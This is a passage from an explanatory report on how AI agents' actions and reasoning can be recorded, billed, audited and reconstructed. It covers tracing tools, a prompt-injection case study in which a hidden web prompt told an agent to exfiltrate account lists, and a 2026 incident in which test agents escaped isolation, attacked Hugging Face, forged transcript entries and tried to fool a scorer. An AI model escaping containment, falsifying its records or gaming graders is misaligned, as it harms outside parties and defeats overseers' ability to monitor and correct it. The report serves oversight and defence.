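If a developer adds a tool in the middle of a conversation, automatic compaction also saves the tool's description inside the encrypted object, where it survives further compactions. The airline would need its own copy of the earlier messages to know which tools the model could call. It could avoid the encrypted object by having the harness write the summaries, but those would lack the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's object carries forward.

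### How long the records last

OpenAI normally stores responses from its main interface for at least 30 days. It also keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law or a safety concern requires longer. For some other interfaces, it keeps conversations until the customer deletes them. If Ortiz disputes her $85 after six weeks, the airline may have only its own copies.

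Eligible OpenAI customers can ask for Zero Data Retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed". It still keeps some data, including images that its software flags as possible child abuse material and data stored by certain features. It can also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for a particular model after giving written notice.

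Tools that run on the provider's servers have their own rules for how long data is kept. If the agent writes a short program to compare fares and runs it in one of OpenAI's containers, OpenAI deletes the container's contents when it expires. The airline has to copy out the program before then if it may need to check the comparison. OpenAI can also contact the booking company's MCP server directly, and the booking company decides how long to keep what it receives.

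### Paying for hidden steps

Hidden reasoning can make up most of the bill. In an example in OpenAI's earlier guide, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens (86 per cent) are hidden reasoning. A customer can pay without getting an answer if the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning when it returns only a short summary or an empty field.

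In 2025, Sun and colleagues measured the ratio of hidden to visible tokens in four OpenAI models. The ratio was lowest for o3 and o4-mini, at about 25 to 1, and highest for o3-mini, at 46 to 1. At 25 to 1, customers see about 4 per cent of the output they pay for.

A dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model produced or run a cheaper model than the one it charged for. Leaving out tool calls, which Sun and colleagues treat in the same way, the extra profit is

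```
reported tokens × rate for the promised model
    - actual tokens × rate for the model used
```

Suppose the provider reports 1,024 tokens at $10 per million but has produced 800 tokens with a model that should cost $4 per million. The overcharge is (1,024 × 10 − 800 × 4) / 1,000,000 dollars, or about 0.7 cents. Nobody would notice that on one booking, but over a million bookings it comes to $7,040. Sun and colleagues argue from the provider's incentives and its customers' inability to check, rather than from a proven case of overcharging.

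One audit they propose is to predict how much reasoning a task should need and compare that with the amount billed. Customers could do this without the provider's help once a suitable predictor existed. To test the idea, the researchers trained small neural networks to predict the length of reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 from only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. One version chose among nine to twelve ranges of length, and picked the right one 22 per cent of the time on mathematics, 34 per cent on programming and 44 per cent on medical questions. Another version estimated the length as a number, and came within 25 per cent of the true length in only 20 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the subject.

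With errors that large, a surprising bill for one booking isn't proof that the provider overcharged. A predictor that used the text of the question would probably do better than one that used only its length, and some of the errors would cancel out over thousands of bills. But the predictor has to be trained on honestly billed examples of the same kind of work. Sun and colleagues concede that the provider may need to release these examples, so the audit could depend on data from the company being audited.

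They also propose that providers commit to their records in advance, with a structure called a Merkle tree. For the reply with 1,024 hidden tokens, it could work like this:

1. The provider adds some random characters to each token, so that nobody can guess it by trying the whole vocabulary, and calculates a hash of the result.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. It repeats this until there is only one, and sends that final hash with the bill.
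3. An auditor picks a position in the list, such as 700. The provider reveals that token, its random characters and the ten other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.
4. If the result matches, the token was already in the list when the provider sent the bill.

If the model had produced only 800 tokens, each randomly chosen position would have a 22 per cent chance of being one of the 224 missing ones. Ten independent checks would expose the provider about 92 per cent of the time, and the auditor would read only a handful of tokens. However, the provider could pad the reasoning with 224 tokens of filler before building the tree and pass every check. Sun and colleagues would also test whether the hidden text contributed anything, which is much harder to judge.

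A provider could show which model ran by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify what software it is running. Sun and colleagues report that this reduces throughput by less than 3 per cent, though the provider would need suitable hardware. The certificate would help an engineer who suspects that the model changed between two bookings, but it wouldn't explain why the model picked the 10:40.

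### Would access for auditors be enough?

Providers explain little in their technical guides about why they hide the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, says that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Neither phrase identifies the danger. OpenAI was more specific when it announced o1, and its reasons included competitive advantage and the ability to monitor untrained reasoning.

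Providers could let independent auditors read the full reasoning in selected cases while ordinary customers continued to get summaries. This should address most of the worry about copying, because a rival would need a great deal of the reasoning to train a model on it. An auditor could read a few hundred examples on the provider's premises and take nothing away. It would also keep the reasoning from people looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

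OpenAI's treatment of its open models suggests that it doesn't always consider raw reasoning too dangerous to show. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives developers a format for returning that model's full reasoning, but adds that OpenAI's hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". Anyone can download and run gpt-oss, so hiding its reasoning would protect very little.

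Ortiz's privacy isn't much of a reason to hide the reasoning about her flight from the airline, because that reasoning presumably repeats information the airline sent. It's a better reason for the provider to delete its copy, and for not showing that copy to the auditor, who would be one more stranger reading about her trip. A customer with Zero Data Retention has asked the provider not to keep a copy.

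The encrypted blocks might let an auditor investigate a complaint without anyone having to store a readable copy of the model's reasoning for every customer. OpenAI returns the blocks by default when it isn't storing responses, so the airline could keep the block from each booking while OpenAI kept only the key. If Ortiz complained, the airline could give an auditor the block from her booking, and OpenAI could decrypt it for the auditor without showing it to the airline. OpenAI would have to agree to this and keep old keys for as long as people might complain.

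Giving auditors access to the reasoning does less to protect it from the pressure to look good, which worries Korbak and colleagues. Confidential audits would keep embarrassing examples out of the newspapers, but if a bad report could delay a product or lead to a fine, the company would have much the same incentive to make the reasoning look good. Auditors could reduce that incentive somewhat by checking how the company trains its models and whether it rewards inoffensive reasoning, instead of grading the reasoning itself.

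### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues would rely mainly on deployers, the companies that run agents or models for other people, to make agents more visible. They assess three measures but do not call for adopting them immediately.

The first is an agent identifier, a label that a deployer attaches to some of an agent's outputs. It could be an extra header on a request to the booking company. It might reveal only that an agent sent the request, or it might identify the airline's particular agent and the people responsible for it. With that information, the booking company could refuse agents that had not passed a security test, or tell an investigator whom to contact. Not everyone who deals with the agent has to see the whole label. A shop needs to know only that the buyer is a program, though a bank might also need to know whose money it is spending.

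The second is real-time monitoring, where software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or stops anything suspicious. A deployer could hold a payment above a certain amount until the user approved it, much as banks hold unusual transactions. Monitoring works best with clear rules, because the software has to act at once. Ortiz's $85 would probably pass, since there's nothing odd about one passenger paying a little more for a better time.

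Chan and colleagues note that monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep a log, which makes it attractive to customers with confidential information. But some problems appear only over time or across many agents. An agent that always picks the flight with the higher commission would look normal on any single booking. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the safety systems it could use with Zero Data Retention judged each interaction separately, while some serious risks might show up only across several. It therefore previewed Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to strengthen its checks across interactions without breaking its retention promise.

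Activity logs, the third measure, are records of an agent's inputs and outputs kept for later study. Chan and colleagues suggest separate logs for tool use, reasoning and memory, because different people need different ones. Someone looking for slow or widespread harm might need logs that outlast the agent. If the airline replaced its agent but gave the new one the old one's memory store, an investigator would have to read both agents' logs as one history.

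Sharing these records could compromise privacy, so Chan and colleagues propose limiting both how much detail a reader gets and how many records. A regulator could receive the share of rebookings that raised the fare, with no names or individual trips. To see Ortiz's own record, the regulator might have to justify the request to a third party. They also suggest that users or their representatives could control the data, so that neither the deployer nor the government had sole control. These limits make surveillance harder, but also make some patterns harder to find, especially for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

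The other objection is that the measures could give a few companies more power. Chan warns that important services might accept only agents from approved deployers, which would leave people with agents that don't suit them or serve their interests. Agents that people run themselves are a problem for the whole scheme, because they have no deployer to label them or watch for abuse. Cloud companies could investigate unusually large workloads, and banks could require a digital signature from every agent, but neither measure would do much about a small agent that runs on someone's own computer and doesn't use a bank.

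The airline could run gpt-oss on its own machines. Its engineer could then read all the model's reasoning and keep it for as long as complaints might arrive. But the airline would have to do its own monitoring and might have to accept a weaker model. And if the payment company took requests only from agents of a few approved providers, the airline would have to go back to renting a model whose reasoning it can't read.

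## What tracing tools record and what they miss

Whether the airline rents its model or runs its own, its engineer can study only what a recorder has captured. The recorder can run in the harness, in a proxy that relays the agent's messages, or in the operating system of the computer that runs the agent. The record of Ortiz's booking differs depending on where the recorder runs.

Recording is the first step in AgentOps. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the practice into monitoring, detecting anomalies, finding their causes and resolving them. They argue that agents need closer monitoring than ordinary online services because operators have to watch the model as well as the code around it.

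### Inside the harness

The harness assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls, so it can record both directly. The usual format is a trace, which engineers have long used to follow one request through many online services. A trace consists of spans, one for each operation. Each span has a start time, an end time, labelled fields and usually a parent, the span of the larger operation it belongs to.

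OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises such records, publishes conventions for agents so that one company's tools can read another's traces. The rebooking might produce this trace (the timings are invented):

```
invoke_agent rebooking_agent                  11.9 s
    retrieval customer_notes                   0.1 s
    chat gpt-5.5-2026-04-23                    2.1 s
    execute_tool get_reservation_details       0.1 s
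    chat gpt-5.5-2026-04-23                    1.8 s
    execute_tool search_direct_flight          0.3 s
    chat gpt-5.5-2026-04-23                    3.0 s
    execute_tool update_reservation_flights    0.6 s
    chat gpt-5.5-2026-04-23                    1.7 s
    execute_tool save_note                     0.1 s
    chat gpt-5.5-2026-04-23                    2.1 s
```

The invoke_agent span covers the whole run and is the parent of all the others. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields on it for the agent's name and version, which would help an engineer compare bookings from before and after an update. Each chat span is one call to the model. The trace shows that the model took 10.7 of the 11.9 seconds. If a tool had failed, its span would have an error type.

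It doesn't show which flight the agent booked. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set a level for each field, and the fields with the most to say about Ortiz's $85 are all optional:

| What a span can hold | Level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and, for a model call, the provider | Required |
| Requested model, conversation identifier | Required when available |
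| Model that answered, token counts, temperature | Recommended |
| Name and description of the tool the agent called | Recommended |
| Instructions, input messages, output messages | Opt-in |
| Arguments and result of a tool call | Opt-in |
| Full list of tools offered to the model | Opt-in |
| Text of a memory search, and the entries it returned | Opt-in |

Opt-in means the recording software leaves the field out unless a developer asks for it. With the default settings, the trace would not contain the 10:40, the $85 or the note about early flights. OpenTelemetry leaves messages out by default because they are often large and sensitive. According to the database company Greptime (2026), a developer can start tracing calls made with OpenAI's Python library by adding one line of code, but has to turn on the capture of prompts and answers separately. Someone who adds the line and gets a tidy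 trace could easily assume it is complete.

OpenTelemetry recommends including the tool's description in each execute_tool span where it is available, which would be useful to the airline. If the booking company added a sentence about mid-morning departures to its search tool's description, that sentence would appear in the trace the next time the agent searched. But the description of a tool that the agent never called would appear only in the full list of tools, which OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out by default because of its size.

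Even with content capture turned on, a trace may not contain every message in full, because the conventions let recording software filter or shorten messages. An engineer who can't find a note in the trace should first check whether the software removed it.

The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The levels in the table come from the version before the move, but Wang describes message content as opt-in in the new repository too. Older recording software is supposed to keep its field names until a developer switches it over, so two agents at the same airline might record the same information under different names.

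The version before the move has no operation for memory. The harness's search for Ortiz's note fits under "retrieval", but saving a new note looks like any other tool call. A background process that rewrote the store would have no standard span. Wang lists memory operations among those the new repository defines. A common name for them could let an engineer search for every run that changed Ortiz's notes. However, the spans appear only if the developers of the memory system or the harness write the code that produces them.

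### At a proxy

A proxy is a server that sits between the agent and a service it uses. The airline sets the harness to send its model requests to the proxy, which forwards them to the provider and can save a copy of each request and response. This requires little change to the harness, and one proxy can serve every agent the airline runs. According to Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, a company that sells such a proxy, it can observe the model requested, the model that answered, delays, errors, token counts and the figures needed to work out costs.

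A proxy that saves full messages would record the note about early flights, because the harness puts the note in the model's input. It would also record the results of the airline's own tools, even though it has no contact with those tools, because the harness sends each result to the model in the next request.

The proxy can't record how the harness put the input together. The memory search ranked Ortiz's old note above her newer one before the request reached the proxy, so the proxy's log would have no record of the newer note. Wang acknowledges this limit and adds that planning and tool work inside the application need their own instruments, as do calls that bypass the proxy.

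The airline could put a second proxy between the harness and its MCP servers to record each tool list, call and result. This proxy would also be a convenient place to check the fingerprints of tool descriptions. It still couldn't record what happens inside the booking company's systems. The OpenTelemetry conventions also define spans for MCP servers, which can join the same trace as the agent's spans, but the booking company would have to produce and share them.

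### In the operating system

Neither of these recorders can follow a script that the agent starts. AgentSight, the system by Zheng and colleagues, records the agent from the operating system instead. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't corrupt memory.

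One of these programs reads the traffic between the agent and the model. That traffic is encrypted on the network, but the agent's computer encrypts each request before sending it and decrypts each reply before using it, often using a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches a probe to the library's SSL_write and SSL_read functions, where the text is readable. Models often send their replies in small pieces, so AgentSight also has to join the pieces.

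A second program monitors what the agent does to the computer, recording when a process starts another process, opens a file or connects to a server. A busy computer produces a great many of these events, so AgentSight tracks which processes descend from the agent, and the kernel passes on only the events from the agent and those processes.

AgentSight then has to match the text to the events. Suppose the agent can also run commands, and Ortiz asks it for a printable itinerary. The model replies with the command "python itinerary.py LO4821", and the operating system records this:

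```
+0.04 s   the agent starts process 4107: python itinerary.py LO4821
+0.18 s   process 4107 opens the file LO4821.json
+0.31 s   process 4107 starts process 4108: curl
+0.42 s   process 4108 connects to an outside server
```

Zheng and colleagues use three signals to link such events to the model's reply:

- Process lineage links process 4108 to the agent, because 4107 started it and the agent started 4107.
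- Timing links events that closely follow a reply. The window is between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so the connection at 0.42 seconds would count under the longest setting but not the shortest.
- Argument matching links events that contain text from the reply. "LO4821" appears in the command and in the name of the file. The outside server appears nowhere in the reply, which might make an engineer wonder why an itinerary needs one.

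Zheng and colleagues' claim that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships" between the model's text and the system's events is too strong, and elsewhere they describe the matching as heuristic. If two agents received replies within the same half-second and started similar commands, timing wouldn't show which reply led to which command. If an agent schedules a script for the evening, the computer's scheduler starts it, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent's process. This is probably why Bao and colleagues found that AgentSight loses such actions.

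The "intent" that AgentSight links to these events is also only text. If the model's written reasoning leaves out what caused the action, AgentSight will correctly match the action to an incomplete explanation.

Operating system events add little information about the $85. The harness calls update_reservation_flights without starting a new program, so the events show little more than a connection to the booking company. The trace doesn't include what that company does on its own servers. The provider's reasoning is also unreadable here, because the provider encrypted it before sending it and AgentSight removes only the network's encryption.

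| Evidence | Recorder in the harness | Proxy for model traffic | AgentSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note in the model's input | With content capture on | If it saves messages | If its probe covers the encryption library |
| Scores from the memory search | With that field on | No | No |
| A program started by the agent's script | No | No | Yes |
| The booking company's work on its servers | Only if the company shares its trace | No | No |
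| Reasoning that the provider encrypted | No | No | No |

An agent also has more trouble interfering with a recorder that runs outside its own software. *Towards an Agent Operating System* cites research in which agents under pressure falsely reported success or deleted evidence of failure, and calls for audit records that an agent can't modify. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a log that the harness keeps on the same machine. It would have more trouble altering what the kernel records, unless it had administrator rights, which might also let it switch the recorder off.

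### What the tests of AgentSight found

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each job three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a codebase | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

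The average increase is 2.9 per cent, which the paper reports as "less than 3%". The 4.9 per cent increase for writing code amounts to 1.1 seconds. Some of that could be chance, because an agent's running time varies with the model's sampled output. There were only three runs of each kind, and the paper doesn't report how much they differed. Compiling presumably starts the most processes and opens the most files, yet it hardly slowed down, so monitoring the system seems to add little running time.

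The other three tests are case studies. In one, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which told it to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as though this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37. Its observer, a second language model, analyzed the merged events and reported an attack with high confidence, noting that the actions didn't fit the agent's task.

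In another case, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the observer model identified the loop. In the last case, six programming agents worked on one project, and some waited for files that others had locked. Zheng and colleagues concluded that clearer roles would save time and tokens.

These cases show that AgentSight can capture such problems, but the paper reports no error rates, so it is unclear how often the tool would miss one or raise a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose the airline runs 10,000 tasks a day and one of them is an attack. If the observer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs, the engineers would get about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Because asking a second model takes time, the observer works in the background,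 so its warning might come after the file has been sent out.

Zheng and colleagues consider their approach more efficient and manageable than a proxy. They may be right, but they timed AgentSight only against runs with no recorder.

### A successful call can still be wrong

A wrong booking also returns a success code, so every span in the trace would show success even if Ortiz had asked to fly on Wednesday. Wang and colleagues list problems inside an agent that occur in its reasoning, planning, actions, memory and environment. A default trace would mainly reveal the ones that cause an error or a delay.

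OpenTelemetry's conventions partly address this with a standard way to attach an evaluation to a trace. A rule, a second model or some other evaluator checks the agent's work, and the trace stores its score and explanation. The airline could write a rule that compares the booked date with the date the customer requested. That rule would catch a Wednesday flight, but it would pass both the 7:05 and the 10:40, since both are on Thursday. A model or a person would have to judge which of the two Ortiz would have called sensible. As Wang stresses, OpenTelemetry only records the result, so the airline still needs a good evaluator.

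*Towards an Agent Operating System* raises a further objection, that spans don't capture "reasoning provenance or memory freshness". Freshness is the easier of the two to add. A retrieval span can list the entries that a search returned, but the conventions ask only for an identifier and a score for each one. The airline could add fields of its own:

```
retrieval customer_notes
    returned entry           note_17, score 0.96
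    added by the airline:
        written              9 April 2026
        source               session 3381, message 4
        newer notes          1
```

From these fields, the engineer would see that the note dates from the spring and that the store holds something newer. That wouldn't establish that the note is out of date, because some preferences last for years and even a week-old note can be wrong. Somebody would still have to compare the two notes or ask Ortiz. MemUse's judge already does part of this work after a run.

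Provenance of reasoning would be a record of which information led to which conclusion. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes "semantic trace correlation", which would trace every output back through the model's reasoning, tool calls and memory searches, and show the age of each memory. The paper lists this as a requirement for a future platform and doesn't test a working version. According to the paper, solving the problem will take new engineering but no new theory.

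It seems reasonable to expect tracing tools to label each tool call and memory, since the harness handles both and could add the labels. For reasoning, a span can hold what the model wrote or the provider's summary of it, but labels can't reveal an influence that the model never put into words. To check whether a note influenced the agent, an engineer would still have to rerun the agent without it. A good trace makes this much easier because it contains the exact input to start from.

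### The cost of keeping everything

OpenTelemetry mentions "high storage costs" as one reason not to record messages by default, but doesn't put a figure on them. The amount depends mostly on how many calls an agent makes. The harness sends the whole conversation with every request, so a trace that saves the full input of each call stores the early messages over and over. If the first input has a tokens, each step adds b more, and the model makes n calls, the trace stores

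```
n × a + b × n(n - 1) / 2   tokens
```

If the rebooking takes five calls, with a first input of 8,000 tokens and 500 more at each step, the trace would store 45,000 tokens, or roughly 180 kilobytes at four characters per token. A million such rebookings would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

By contrast, a programming agent that makes 200 calls and adds 800 tokens to the input each time would produce a trace of about 17.5 million tokens, or 70 megabytes, in a single run. The last input contains only 167,200 tokens but includes nearly everything in the earlier ones. An operator could reduce the 70 megabytes to less than one by saving each message once, along with a record of what the harness added or removed before each call. For live systems that produce a lot of data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only references to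 it in the spans. This also lets the airline give more people access to the timings than to Ortiz's messages.

That separation matters because a full record is sensitive. It would include Ortiz's trips and the sentence about her sister. A recorder that reads decrypted traffic could also capture the access tokens the harness attaches to its requests, and anyone who stole the record could try to use them.

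Reviewing the record takes longer than storing it. In AgentSight's test with six programming agents, 3,153 events remained after the system merged related ones. A person spending ten seconds on each would need almost nine hours to read them. The 37 merged events from the hidden-prompt test would take about six minutes, but only if the person already knew which run to look at. A second model could read far more. In the programming example, reading the conversation once would take 167,200 tokens, about 1 per cent of what the agent read over 200 calls. The real saving would be smaller, since providers can reuse earlier computation for the agent's repeated input. Machine review could still cost much less than the work it checks, but the reviewing model might not find the right problems.

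Many operators save money by sampling, or keeping only a fraction of their traces. If the airline kept 5 per cent at random, it would have a one in twenty chance of still having Ortiz's. Choosing better than at random is difficult at the start of a run. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should supply certain fields as soon as a span begins because they can matter for this choice. For a model call, these are the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server, none of which indicates that a booking will go wrong.

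The airline could wait until each run ends and keep the full record only if the agent charged a card. It would then have the trace of the Thursday booking, including the note about early flights. But the agent wrote that note in a separate session in the spring. If it charged nothing in that session, the airline would have discarded Ortiz's message explaining that she meant only one trip.

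## Whether a failure can be reconstructed afterwards

An engineer without a complete trace may not be able to reproduce an agent's failure by running the agent again. Programmers find many ordinary bugs by repeating the steps that led to a failure until it recurs, but an agent that booked the wrong flight for Ortiz may book the right one when it gets the same request again.

### Why a second run may not fail

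Part of the problem is chance. Suppose the agent picks the wrong day in 2 per cent of runs. The chance that an engineer sees at least one failure in n reruns is

```
1 - 0.98^n
```

which is 33 per cent for 20 reruns and 64 per cent for 50. It takes 149 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance. Twenty correct bookings in a row therefore don't show that Ortiz's complaint was mistaken. The engineer could make the model always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, though small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still tip a close choice. But a mistake that began with an unlikely token might never appear at that setting.

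Circumstances also change between the first run and a rerun. By the time Ortiz complains, the 10:40 may be full, the booking company may have reworded a tool description, and the provider may have replaced the model. The first run may itself have changed the agent's memory, as the Thursday booking did, so a rerun would start with information the original agent didn't have. A rerun on the live system could also charge Ortiz's card again.

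For a faithful replay, the airline would need to have saved at least this much:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full input and output of every model call | The engineer can't restart the agent from the middle of the run |
| The model's version and settings | A different model may not make the same mistake |
| Every tool result and web page, as the agent received it | The live service may now return something else |
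| The memory store as it was before the run | Later notes get into the rerun |
| The version and settings of the harness | A new prompt template or compaction limit changes the input |
| The time of each step | The engineer can't put the actions of several agents in order |

The airline can save most of what a replay needs, but it can't save a model it rents. Once the provider withdraws that version of the model, nobody outside the provider can run it again. The encrypted reasoning is also useful for a replay only while the provider still accepts it.

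During the replay, the harness answers each tool call with the saved result instead of contacting the service. This works until the agent makes a call that has no saved result, for example by searching for Friday flights when the original agent searched only for Thursday ones. The engineer can stop there or connect the agent to a copy of the reservation system, restored to its state on the day of the original run. The airline could make such a copy of its own database, but not of the booking company's.

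The engineer can test a suspicion without an exact replay by rerunning the agent from just before the suspected mistake, with and without one change, as with Ortiz's note. But this requires some idea of which step to suspect.

### Which step is to blame

Suppose the airline now divides the work among three agents: a planner, a searcher and a booker. Ortiz asks for a flight to Denver on Thursday 12 November, and this happens:

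| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for flights to Denver on 12 November |
| 2 | Searcher | Searches for 11 November and finds a seat on the 10:40 |
| 3 | Searcher | Sends the planner a price and an offer code, but no date |
| 4 | Planner | Passes the offer code to the booker |
| 5 | Booker | Books the offer |
| 6 | Booker | Receives a confirmation dated 11 November and reports "Booked" |
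| 7 | Planner | Tells Ortiz that she is flying on Thursday |

Every call succeeds. The wrong date enters the run five steps before the message to Ortiz. She can see the error only at step 7, and probably won't recognise it until she gets to the airport on Thursday, a day after her flight has left.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a rule for such cases. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps left alone and the later ones adjusted to fit. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest:

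```
decisive steps = all steps t such that the run failed,
                 but succeeds once step t is corrected
step to blame  = the earliest decisive step
```

Correcting step 2 would have put Ortiz on the right flight. So would correcting step 6, if the booker had noticed the date and changed the booking. Step 3 may count as well, because the planner might have spotted the wrong date if the searcher had included it. The rule assigns the failure to step 2 and the searcher.

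An engineer might still prefer to fix step 6, since a booker that checks dates would catch this mistake whatever its cause. The definition also assumes that everything goes well after the correction. A real agent could find the right flight and then fail in some other way, so correcting a step usually makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Under the rule, an agent is always at fault, although the airline could have prevented the problem by requiring a date with every offer code.

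Zhang and colleagues used the rule to build Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks were questions that needed research, often on the web. Three experts marked the agent and step to blame in each log by reading and discussing the logs, not by correcting steps and rerunning the systems. The work took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own first answers.

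The researchers then gave the logs to language models. One method showed the model the whole log at once. Another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and a third had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. On logs from the one hand-designed system, no method found the right step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

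For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark every error they found in 148 traces. The annotators marked 841 errors and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. In Ortiz's case they would probably have marked both the wrong search and the unread confirmation. The categories include faults outside the model, such as a misleading tool definition or a service that refuses requests when it receives too many. Models were then tested on finding the errors, and the main measure counted an answer only if both the location and the category were right. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

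Some of TRAIL's errors are a little artificial, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the programming agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more mistakes. But the traces are in OpenTelemetry's format, so the task resembles what an engineer at the airline would face.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so these scores don't show what a current model could do. Researchers still use TRAIL. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) tests a newer diagnostic framework on it, with separate measures for finding an error, naming its type and doing both. On a related task in A3Bench, also from 2026, the system by Liu and colleagues found the earlier error behind a later step less than half the time, so an engineer would have to check its answers. A3Bench's questions and traces differ too much from those in Who&When to compare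 the results directly.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the internet and from the others. Some found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

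OpenAI published its account, a technical report, on 26 August. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

They had far better records than any customer gets. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full, unsummarised reasoning. They also had a copy of the improvised message board on which the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files.

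METR began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later repeated the test on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

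OpenAI then supplied every transcript from the relevant tests that mentioned the board. This time the investigators' software found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages, and slightly more than 90 per cent of what those agents had done on the board. They learned only after receiving this larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

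The records showed that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could trace a project from the agent that suggested it to the agents that took it up. It could also identify one agent that coordinated many of the others and issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

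Other parts of the story remained uncertain:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that recovering them all would take too much time and computing. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- When an agent's environment reset itself, its recent activity disappeared from the transcript. By METR's estimate, this removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also ended too early.
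- At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls. At first, the agents could only add forged text to a command's real output, but they later learned to hide that output or to run a different command from the one recorded. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a better forgery would have been harder to detect.
- Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks that something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what.

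The falsified calls mean that a transcript can't be assumed to be a neutral record. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not a human investigator. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of falsified results in the transcripts it received, unless OpenAI means different logs or different attempts.

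OpenAI had stopped using the main model and locked away its weights. This was sensible for safety, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun the model to settle such questions. OpenAI did build a new test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments on a model it doesn't name, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness that its customers use. The result suggests that the instructions and harness mattered a great deal, but not that the same change would have prevented the July attack.

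Zhang and colleagues' rule would be hard to apply here because it assumes that agents take turns, and hundreds of these agents acted at once. Many events could also count as the earliest decisive mistake. One agent opened the board, another posted working passwords, and OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without understanding what the agents were doing. Training may have contributed even earlier. When OpenAI searched its old training runs, it found agents that had earned rewards by breaking out of their tasks, and this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

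METR didn't check this last explanation, because the agreed scope excluded training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, covering the root causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### How investigators inferred the agents' motives

The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

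METR's investigators had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason the model found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
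| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two reasons hard to tell apart. An agent might have looked for another agent's record to see how the scorer had reacted.

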